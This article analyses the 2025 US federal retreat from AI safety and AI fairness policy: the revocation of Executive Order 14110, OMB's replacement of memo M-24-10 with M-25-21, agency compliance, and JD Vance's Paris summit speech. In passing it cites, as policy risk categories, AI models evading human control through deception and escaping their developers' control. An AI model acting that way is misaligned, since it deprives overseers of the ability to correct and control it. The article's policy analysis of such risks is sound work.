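# The 2025 US federal turn against AI safety and AI bias policy

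## Federal AI policy before January 2025

In 2025 the administration of President Donald Trump dismantled federal rules meant to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and rules meant to stop AI systems from discriminating against people. Both sets of rules had come to depend largely on Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. A president can use an executive order, which is a directive to federal agencies, to exercise powers that Congress has already granted, and a later president can revoke it without asking Congress. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

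### The two agendas and the quarrel between them

The catastrophic-risk agenda is policy aimed at preventing large-scale harm from advanced AI, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, or loss of human control over AI. Its supporters included academic and nonprofit researchers on AI safety and, at least in public, the heads of the leading AI companies. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Supporters worry mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and about what the next ones will be able to do.

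The fairness agenda is policy aimed at AI systems that treat people worse because of their race, sex, disability or similar traits, for example in hiring, lending or policing. Its supporters included civil-rights organizations such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and scholars who had measured this discrimination in products already on sale. The systems are often much simpler than a frontier model, and a program that scores rental applicants can discriminate in this way.

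Many people held both agendas, but some supporters of the fairness agenda argued that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention, money and law away from harms AI already does. This has become known as the distraction argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lays it out formally. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has certain effects, including more hype about AI and more investment in it. The second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from current harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the paper challenges both of them. A simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT drew interest and money into generative AI, and the faster development then gave people more reason to worry about catastrophe. Even if the talk did bring in money, somebody would still have to show that the money was taken away from work on current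 harms.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to existential-risk narratives. The participants grew more concerned about catastrophic risks and no less concerned about current harms, which suggests that one worry does not crowd out the other in individuals. The experiment does not show whether the two compete in government, where staff, budgets and legislative time are limited, and the review leaves open the effects on funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the opposing view, that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

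Others reject the choice between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI systems can magnify existential risks, so work on present harms is partly work on preventing catastrophe. Biden's order took no position on this debate, but in practice it relied on one government being able to pursue both agendas at once.

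### What the order demanded of AI developers

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register, addressed both AI safety and AI bias from its first paragraph. In the opening section, Biden listed discrimination and bias in the same sentence as risks to national security. One of the eight principles that followed was that AI must be safe and secure, and another committed the administration to "advancing equity and civil rights".

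The strongest safety provision was a reporting requirement. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These were models trained on broad data, generally without human labeling, that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and worked across many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. A model met the definition even if its developer released it with safeguards against these uses.

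Companies had to tell the government about three things:

- any training of such models, under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated threats;
- who owned and possessed the model weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief needs to run the model), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

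Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. During that period, a company that had not tested for self-replication had no results on it to report. Biden did not set a score that models had to reach or give any official the power to delay a release.

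The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make sure American industry can supply the national defense. The act also lets the government demand information from companies, including for studies of what the industrial base can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that ran the scheme, argued in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government needed to know which models existed, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. BIS said the government also needed to prepare the defense industry for adversaries and non-state actors who might use such models to develop weapons. The argument fits the statute best where it concerns supply to the military. It fits less well where it concerns a model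 that could help a lone amateur with a pathogen, though BIS made that case too.

Which models did the duty cover? Nobody can measure the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, but a developer knows roughly how much computing it plans to use. Biden therefore set interim thresholds in computing power, for the Commerce Department to revise later:

| What triggered a report | Interim threshold |
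|---|---|
| Training a general model | more than 10^26 operations in total |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations in total |
| Holding a computing cluster | capacity of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

The cluster threshold covered machines that could produce a reportable general model in weeks. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach 10^26 operations. This assumes that every chip works at its theoretical peak the whole time, which does not happen in practice. At 40 percent of peak, the same run would take about 29 days. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, and the same cluster at peak would pass it in under 17 minutes.

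BIS proposed counting the multiplication of two numbers and the addition of a third as two operations, in line with industry convention. A developer who counted them as one would have reported half as many operations.

On January 26, 2024, BIS put the reporting duty into effect by sending a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed replacing the survey with quarterly reports covering work planned for the next six months. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that the general threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected reporting to take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if 15 companies reported.

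Biden also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to start work on rules for cloud providers. The rules would require providers to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help carry out cyberattacks.

### Civil rights and the government's own AI

In the order's civil-rights section, Biden mostly told agencies to apply existing laws and to explain to others how those laws covered AI. The section has no counterpart to the reporting duty.

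The Attorney General was to convene the heads of the federal civil-rights offices within 90 days and report within a year on AI in criminal justice, including its use in sentencing, bail and predictive policing. The Secretary of Labor was to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. The Secretary of Housing and Urban Development was to issue guidance on how tenant screening and targeted housing advertisements could violate fair-housing and credit law. The Secretary of Agriculture was to issue guidance for programs such as food assistance so that people could appeal automated decisions to a human.

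Biden's order only "encouraged" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider requiring the firms they regulate to check their loan underwriting models for disparities between groups. Both are independent regulators, which the order's definition of "agency" excludes. Some binding rules did appear in this period. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to a final rule on how nondiscrimination requirements in health programs apply to AI.

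The strictest fairness rules applied to the government itself. Biden instructed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to set minimum practices for agencies' use of AI, including steps against disparate impact. Under the legal doctrine of that name, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others and isn't justified by need. OMB director Shalanda Young gave the resulting memorandum, M-24-10, the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* and issued it on March 28, 2024.

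M-24-10 has two categories of sensitive AI. AI is "rights-impacting" when its output is a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or entity that has a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity, or access to critical services. AI is "safety-impacting" when its output could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB listed uses that it presumed to be rights-impacting, including screening job applicants, predicting crime and scoring credit, and uses that it presumed to be safety-impacting, including running a dam, steering a vehicle and moving a robot arm around a workplace. Medical diagnosis was on both lists.

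The word "safety" had two meanings in federal AI policy. OMB's M-24-10 covered safety-impacting systems used by agencies, which were usually ordinary software in places where errors could injure people. The catastrophic-risk agenda concerned what a frontier model could do, whoever used it. The two overlapped in a few entries in M-24-10, such as controlling the design of hazardous biological agents, but abolishing the memo would not have affected the duty to report training runs.

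For both categories, Young required agencies to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team evaluate it, and monitor it afterwards. Rights-impacting AI had further requirements. An agency using AI to flag fraudulent benefit claims, for example, had to check whether the model was using other data as a stand-in for race or age, test whether its accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups, and reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. It also had to tell people when the system's output had contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, give them a human review. It did not have to let them opt out, because OMB made an exception for fraud detection. An agency that could not comply by December 1, 2024 had to stop using the system.

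Agencies could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement after finding that it would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum did not cover national security systems or private uses of AI. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the ACLU, called it "an important step, but only a step", and pointed out that uses by national security agencies and state governments remained largely unchecked.

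NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) predates the order and has less legal force. Congress called for the framework in a 2020 act, and NIST released it in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for any organization that builds or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set up responsibilities), map (identify the risks in context), measure, and manage. It does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. Its traits of a trustworthy system include "safe" and "fair – with harmful bias managed". NIST distinguished bias built into institutions and their data, bias from statistical error, and bias in human judgment, and stressed that all three can arise without any intent to discriminate. The framework also calls for a demographically diverse team to inform decisions about risk. Biden built on the framework by ordering a companion guide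 for generative AI and drawing on it for OMB's minimum practices.

For an AI company in late 2024, the catastrophic-risk half of the order created a new but narrow legal duty that would affect perhaps a dozen firms. The fairness half added few new requirements unless the company sold to the government, in which case its customers had tests to pass. Civil-rights statutes still applied to the company. Federal agencies, by contrast, had detailed obligations on fairness and on the physical safety of their own systems. The new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department depended on companies' cooperation to test frontier models.

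### The promise to repeal

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, weeks after the order was signed, Trump promised to cancel it and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (Lovelace, 2024). The Republican Party (2024) made repeal party policy in the platform it published on July 8, 2024. Under the heading "Champion Innovation", alongside its positions on cryptocurrency and space, the party said the order "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". It said Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

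The complaint about innovation reflects accelerationist policy, which treats faster building and adoption of AI as the main goal and restrictions as the main danger. Fortune (2024) reported that JD Vance, Trump's running mate, had ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit AI regulation, and that these ties had influenced his views. The complaint is hard to reconcile with BIS's figures for the reporting duty of at most 15 companies and 5,000 hours a year. It is a stronger objection to what the duty might have become, since models were getting larger and the Commerce Department could change the thresholds.

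The complaint about ideology clearly applied to the equity provisions, but it is more doubtful that it applied to anything resembling censorship. The civil-rights section of Biden's executive order dealt with decisions about people, in matters like housing, hiring and bail, and hardly at all with what a chatbot may say. The closest the order came to regulating chatbot speech was having OMB recommend that agencies test generative AI for "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs". A reader who distrusted the people defining "misleading" could interpret that as a speech rule.

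Other critics objected to the White House's method. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree", as quoted in *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. That objection would apply equally to an order with no equity provisions.

The platform's two sentences on AI do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and they do not distinguish the order's provisions on those risks from its provisions on discrimination. A voter reading them in July 2024 could tell that Republicans planned to repeal the whole order, but not whether they opposed testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Time reported that the pledge worried some AI experts.

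## How Executive Order 14110 was revoked and what replaced it

### Two orders in three days

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office by signing *Executive Order 14148* (2025), titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The new order cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by the count Trump gave two months later in *Executive Order 14236* (2025). Executive Order 14110 is item (ggg) on the list, which also includes orders on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and sanctions in the West Bank.

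Trump justified the revocations as a group, objecting to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs, Biden's border policy, and "climate extremism", which he said had raised inflation and overburdened businesses with regulation. He did not mention AI. The objection to DEI is the most relevant to Biden's AI order, which included equity among its principles. Trump's first instruction for carrying out the revocations was for agencies to end "unlawful and radical DEI ideology". Revoking the AI order also ended the duty to report on frontier models, and Trump gave no reason for ending it.

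Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148. Many summaries instead credit a later order, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed on January 23. The mistake is easy to make because Trump wrote in its opening section that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", and the claim also appears in the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. But the later sections revoke nothing, and Executive Order 14110 is already described as "revoked" in section 5. In a March 17 letter to the Speaker of the House, which Congress printed as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump confirmed that Executive Order 14148 had revoked Biden's order. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, gives the same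 account.

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 in one order and issued Executive Order 14179 three days later with a different justification. Only the second justification was about AI. In it, he called existing policies barriers to innovation and wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The administration uses "ideological bias" to mean political or social judgments built into what an AI model says, not a model's unequal treatment of people. Mistakenly crediting Executive Order 14179 with the revocation makes it seem that Trump cancelled Biden's order for these reasons, which he had not yet published. He did not discuss in either order whether advanced models might escape human control or help people build weapons.

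In practice, the second order, Executive Order 14179, set up the AI part of a wider review. Trump had already told his domestic and economic policy directors to review everything done under the 78 documents revoked on January 20. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, is therefore not quite right that the revocation left agencies' earlier actions unaddressed. Executive Order 14179 gave the AI review to Trump's science adviser, his special advisor for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. They had to identify any action that was or might be inconsistent with, or an obstacle to, the policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance".

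That is a low bar, and agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever failed it, as far as the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every available exemption until they could. Trump also ordered an AI Action Plan within 180 days and gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on buying AI, M-24-18, "as necessary".

### What lapsed and what stayed in force

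The revocation immediately ended the duty to report large training runs. Biden's order had told the Commerce Department to require the reports, set interim computing thresholds and listed what companies had to disclose. Commerce could in principle have kept demanding the information under the Defense Production Act, but it no longer had a presidential instruction to do so.

A final regulation would have been harder to remove, because an agency generally has to publish its plan to repeal one, take comments and give reasons that a court can examine. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office. It stayed a proposal, which the agency could abandon simply by not finalizing it.

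Agencies had already carried out much of the rest, because Biden had set short deadlines. By the end of March 2024, they had confirmed completing all the actions due within 90 and 150 days, according to Industrial Cyber's *White House issues policy on AI risk mitigation and benefits*. Brookings reports that at least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by that July. Revocation exposed guidance and other continuing policies to the new review, but it could not undo finished studies or appointments.

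Other measures survived because they had their own legal basis. A final rule stays in force until the agency repeals it, so the 2024 rule on nondiscrimination in health programs remained in force after the order was revoked. NIST's risk framework came from a 2020 statute. The AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement with their developers, also continued, under a new name from mid-2025. In his March letter, Trump told Congress that the national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which Barack Obama declared in 2015 and Biden's order had amended, remained in effect. Part of the legal basis for Biden's planned rules on cloud providers therefore survived, although the instruction to write them had been revoked.

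M-24-10 had the firmest legal basis of all. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces it to Biden's order and two statutes, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 and the AI in Government Act, which Congress passed in 2020. Both acts required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The 2022 act also tied that guidance to principles from Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020 and which neither he nor Biden has rescinded. OMB therefore had to have some memorandum on agency AI, and the 2020 act requires agencies to publish plans for complying with it every two years until 2036.

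On January 20, Trump also revoked Executive Order 14091, another of Biden's directives. OMB had taken the definitions of "equity", "algorithmic discrimination" and "underserved communities" in its memo M-24-10 from that order. For ten weeks, agencies were still bound by the memo's instructions to protect equity, although the order that defined the term had been revoked.

### M-25-21 against M-24-10

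On April 3, 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). In a White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of OMB's technology office explained that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". By Friedler and Selbst's count, the new memo is about a third shorter than the old one, with roughly 9,700 words compared to 14,700.

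| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses | "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | one category, "high-impact" |
| Deadline for compliance | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Systems that do not comply | stop using them | stop using them |
| Testing before use | in real-world conditions | against expected real-world outcomes |
| Weighing benefit and risk | agencies "should not" proceed unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | an official signs to accept the risk |
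| Gaps between demographic groups | test for them and reduce harmful ones | no specific duty |
| Telling people about adverse decisions | required | not required |
| Opting out in favor of a human | where practicable, with exceptions | not required |
| Human review and appeal | where practicable | when appropriate |
| Pilot projects | no general exemption | exempt if limited in scale and duration, and certified by the chief AI officer |
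| Who may exclude a listed use | the chief AI officer alone, after a risk assessment | "an appropriate agency official", in writing |
| Waivers | chief AI officer decides, tells OMB within 30 days, publishes a summary | the same |

M-25-21 still excludes national security systems, and both memos exempt intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. OMB had already required a summary of each waiver in 2024, although Brookings describes the public disclosure of waivers as new.

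Merging the two categories barely changed which systems the rules cover. OMB combined the two old definitions and dropped the reference to the climate and environment. It also shortened the list of uses it presumes to be sensitive. It removed election infrastructure and a range of education uses, as Friedler and Selbst note, along with copying a person's voice or likeness without consent, detecting emotions, screening tenants and advising on child custody. Some of these could still meet the general definition, which includes access to housing and education, but agency staff now have to decide that themselves. The list still includes the design of hazardous biological agents, one of the few entries relevant to the catastrophic-risk agenda.

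OMB cut the fairness provisions more deeply. Friedler and Selbst found that it had removed the words "equity" and "bias" from the memo, even in the term "automation bias", which means people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much and has nothing to do with race or sex. Agencies no longer have to put officials responsible for equity on their AI governance boards, though they must still include those responsible for civil rights. They previously had to reduce harmful disparities, including lawful ones, but now must look for effects that may violate civil-rights law and "implement appropriate mitigations".

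Friedler and Selbst think OMB probably weakened the rules deliberately, though they take seriously the possibility that it was only tidying up. Merging the categories had made much of the old text redundant, and the drafters clearly wanted a shorter document. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo and might be expected to defend it, but a comparison of the two texts supports her. In 2024, OMB's list of risk factors included outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect". In 2025, OMB changed this to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The new phrase is one word longer, so brevity does not explain the change, and it omits discriminatory effects, the subject of disparate-impact doctrine.

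OMB could not drop discrimination altogether, because Congress had included civil rights in the 2020 act. Agencies must still record in their impact assessments how a system may affect civil rights and how they plan to mitigate harms such as "unlawful discrimination". How much this requires depends on what the administration counts as unlawful, and later in April Trump turned federal policy against disparate impact.

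On the same day, OMB issued a second memorandum, M-25-22, which replaced M-24-18 and covers buying AI. Both procurement memos refer agencies to the main memo for risk practices, so a vendor selling a high-impact system has to help its customer meet M-25-21. Under the old procurement memo, OMB (2024) had called for privacy officials to take part early in purchases. M-25-22 requires agencies to assemble teams from their legal, technical, privacy and civil-liberties staff, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*.

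The differences are mostly commercial. Agencies must favor AI made in the United States, and vendors may not train commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. Brookings presents the consent requirement as a change, though OMB had already recommended such contract terms in M-24-10. Brookings also notes that neither memo binds private companies directly. Agencies have to put the requirements into their contracts, under rules that cover solicitations issued after October 1, 2025.

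### A fraud model under both sets of rules

Suppose an agency uses a model to flag benefit claims that look fraudulent, and suspends payment on those claims. The 2024 memo lists this use as rights-impacting, and the 2025 memo lists it as high-impact. Under either memo, the agency must complete the basic steps of testing, assessment, independent review and monitoring, and train the staff who act on the flags. If it does none of this and has no waiver, it must stop using the model.

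In a hypothetical case, the model wrongly flags 2 percent of honest claimants in a group that makes up three-quarters of applicants, and 6 percent in the group that makes up the rest. The overall rate of false flags is 3 percent. M-24-10 required the agency to compare the groups, which would have shown that honest people in the smaller group were three times as likely to lose their payments temporarily. The agency would then have had to act if the gap amounted to harmful bias. Under M-25-21, it can test the model and report the overall rate without calculating the group rates. A careful civil-rights office would still calculate them, but OMB no longer requires it.

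The agency also no longer has to tell a wrongly flagged claimant that AI contributed to the decision, so she may not think to challenge the model. Other laws will often entitle her to notice of the suspension itself, and she can still ask for a human review when the agency thinks one is appropriate. The end of the opt-out does not affect her because fraud detection was always exempt.

The Small Business Administration's (SBA) history with such models suggests that the text of the rules was not all that mattered. *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*, an article in the trade publication FedScoop, reports that the agency deployed a machine-learning tool against fraud in pandemic loan programs in 2021 and later discontinued it. An internal inventory from 2024 listed 21 uses of AI. By March 2025 the SBA had retired or paused every AI use it had ever deployed, partly to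 check them against Trump's new orders. It then began pilots, including one to test whether AI could report fraud in some of its program data.

The SBA published no inventory of its AI until March 2026, although a 2022 law required one every year. Outsiders therefore had no public record of its fraud tool while Biden's memo was in force. The new pilot may not have to meet the minimum practices, because OMB exempts small, short trials that a chief AI officer has certified.

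### Compliance and waivers

Agencies had followed the old memo unevenly. In the inventories they published after the 2024 election, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) listed 229 uses of AI, 145 of them rights- or safety-impacting, and had extensions for almost all of those. Its assessments of the rest were thorough. For a model that predicts suicide risk, staff wrote that bias could lead to unfair allocation of care and described how they checked for it across demographic groups. The Justice Department listed 240 uses, 140 of them rights- or safety-impacting, and took no extensions. For every use in operation that it had to assess, it listed the key risks as "None". Friedler and Selbst cite the contrast as a warning about leaving so much to agencies.

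FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the new deadline of April 3, 2026. The results, reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, were again mixed. The VA had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrawn four others from deployment. That is a clear advance on a year of extensions, although a completed field does not prove the testing was good. The Labor Department reported it had paused or discontinued whatever fell short. NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The State Department gave no information on appeals for either of its two remaining systems.

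The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security had neither posted updates nor answered. Homeland Security's silence matters most for civil rights because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by face during law enforcement. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

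Some agencies complied with the rules by deciding that certain AI uses were not covered. The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. They are also easier to make than in 2024, when only a chief AI officer could exclude a listed use and had to report the exclusion to OMB within 30 days. FedScoop had already reviewed agencies' compliance plans and found wide differences in how carefully agencies proposed to identify high-impact AI.

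Formal waivers have been rare. The National Archives promised to grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", the National Law Review reports. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it may not have needed a waiver. The low number is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency can also avoid the rules by reclassifying a system, calling it a pilot or publishing nothing. Agencies also have more AI to supervise, with about 3,600 uses reported for 2025, 70 percent more than the year before.

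### The objection that little changed

One could argue that the revocation was mostly symbolic. Agencies had already finished a large share of Biden's assignments, and cancelling those had no effect. OMB's rules for the government's own use of AI rested partly on statutes, and OMB largely rebuilt them. Brookings finds the continuity between the old and new memos "more striking than the change", and Friedler and Selbst agree about the structure. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told FedScoop that the Trump memo kept a significant number of the Biden practices, which he saw as a sign of wide support for them.

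The objection is largely right about the physical safety of government systems. An agency that runs a dam or a robot arm with AI has much the same duties as before, with a later deadline. But the delay was a setback, because M-24-10's minimum practices had been binding for only four months when OMB replaced them, and agencies then had another year to document that they met the new ones.

About half of the fairness agenda survived. Agencies still have to assess effects on civil rights and stop using AI systems whose risks they cannot control, but they no longer have to measure disparities between groups or tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The people affected would notice those losses more than anything that survived, and comparisons of the old and new policies' structure give the losses too little weight.

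The objection fails for the catastrophic-risk agenda because it counts completed tasks as if they were all alike. Most tasks with deadlines of 90 or 150 days were things an agency could do once, such as writing a report or appointing an official. Reporting on frontier models was a continuing duty, and its value depended on companies telling the government about each new training run. Neither of OMB's April memos replaced it, since both concern the AI that agencies use themselves. Few models had reached the reporting threshold when Trump cancelled the duty, and companies had not yet started most of the training runs it was written for.

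## The Vice President's speech at the Paris summit

In January 2025, Trump ended the requirement to report on frontier models without giving a reason. Three weeks later, on February 11, Vice President JD Vance gave world leaders a general argument for putting AI safety second, in a speech of about fifteen minutes at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Roll Call published the transcript as *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

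Earlier summits at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024 had concentrated on the dangers of advanced AI. French President Emmanuel Macron had moved the subject from safety to investment and adoption before Vance arrived, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The British had capped attendance at 100 people, while the French brought in more than 1,000 and announced over €109 billion in investment commitments. Vance's speech therefore gave a justification for a shift already under way and tied it to the administration's complaint about ideological bias.

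### The argument

Vance opened by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety. He promised to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", to avoid excessive regulation, to keep AI free from ideological bias, and to make it a source of jobs. He spread the reasoning behind these promises across the speech. Put in order, it has four premises:

1. AI offers a new industrial revolution, on the scale of the steam engine or Bessemer steel.
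2. That revolution will never come if overregulation deters innovators from taking risks.
3. The people who demand the most aggressive regulation are very often those who already lead the market, so politicians should ask whether a safety rule serves the public or the incumbent.
4. Governments, businesses and nonprofits have used AI to advance unpopular and "downright ahistorical social agendas".

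He concluded that leaders should focus on building AI, and the power plants and chip factories it needs. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

Vance's premises about the industrial revolution and overregulation only support a conclusion about *excessive* regulation, which hardly anyone defends. To justify playing down safety, he also had to show that the proposed safety rules were excessive, but he did not discuss any of them. His examples of bad regulation were two European laws. He attacked the Digital Services Act for making platforms police misinformation, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, for compliance costs that had led some small firms to block European users. Neither law is mainly about AI or deals with catastrophic risk.

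Vance also credited America's lead in AI to its "open regulatory environment". Biden's order had been part of that environment for almost fifteen months, so his claim implies that the order had not yet done much damage.

Vance complained about safety and bias side by side, moving within about a minute and a half from overregulation to "massive players" who want to censor users, then to incumbents who ask for safety rules, and then to social agendas. Large AI companies connect the two complaints, because he suspected them both of wanting safety rules for their own benefit and of controlling what people think. He did not argue that safety rules cause ideological bias, or that the people who worry about catastrophe were pushing the social agendas.

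Vance treated attention as scarce, as do critics who argue that talk of AI safety distracts from present harms, but he wanted it to go to economic growth rather than to people already harmed by unfair AI systems. He never mentioned discrimination in hiring, lending or policing. The present harms he did acknowledge, such as surveillance, propaganda and the theft of American technology, were mostly the work of foreign governments.

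Near the end of the speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, and compared AI to weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. He then added that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window, but focus matters". Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, read this charitably in *Emergency blog post*, suggesting that Vance might accept safety rules if they were light, aimed only at the most extreme risks, and free of Big Tech's influence. He inferred the focus on extreme risks by elimination, since Vance had played down all the others.

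The speech offers some support for this. Vance promised to protect AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to keep adversaries from gaining capabilities that "threaten all of our people". But those are dangers from hostile states. He said nothing about an American model escaping its developers' control or helping an amateur make a pathogen, and Brundage conceded that Vance had not quite said he was open to any new regulation. The qualification left the administration free to address frontier risk later without committing it to do so.

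### Whom safety rules protect

Companies sometimes support a rule because it hurts their rivals more than it hurts them. Whether a safety rule works that way depends on whom it covers. Biden's reporting requirement had such a high computing threshold that it covered a few large companies at most. The startups and graduate students whom Vance promised not to "snuff out" had nothing to report. Such a rule initially burdens only the incumbents.

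The advantage can reverse later. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller firms, but the cost of a legal and testing team does not fall in proportion to a firm's size. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 10 percent for one that takes in $100 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years, and the smaller company may be able to afford it. By then the incumbent will have paid for its compliance team, come to know the regulators, and perhaps helped write their standards.

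So Vance's worry, like the Republican platform's complaint about innovation, is mainly about what a threshold rule may become, and regulators can guard against that by raising the threshold. Biden's reporting duty would have taken roughly two months of one person's work a year, which would not have kept out anyone who could pay for the training run. Vance's GDPR example does show compliance costs falling on small firms, but the GDPR covers businesses of almost any size, and a high threshold avoids that problem.

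The incumbents at the Paris summit disagreed about regulation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on governments to enforce transparency about AI companies' safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had published its own plan in September 2023, so a rule requiring one would have burdened it less than a newcomer. Vance's suspicion that incumbents seek rules for their own benefit is reasonable in that case. But incumbents can also have selfish reasons for opposing rules, and not all of them wanted more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the summit that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", as the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* reports.

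Brundage agreed that governments should beware of industry capture, but pointed out that many people outside Big Tech were also warning of serious near-term risks. He wrote that company heads kept raising the alarm even though they had little to gain from it under this administration. A week before the summit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts had published the first International AI Safety Report, which Brundage considered well protected from industry influence. A legislator who suspects a company's motives has good reason to look for evidence from someone else, but Vance did not address the evidence that was available.

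In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green agreed with Vance that large companies can benefit from regulatory barriers. They argued that anyone who takes that concern seriously should also ask whether a few powerful companies ought to dominate the AI economy at all. Vance had once called for breaking up Google and had praised Lina Khan, who took an aggressive approach to antitrust as head of the Federal Trade Commission. But by February 2025 Khan was stepping down and her successor was signaling a retreat from her policies, so they doubted that the administration would act on the concern.

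### What the image generators show

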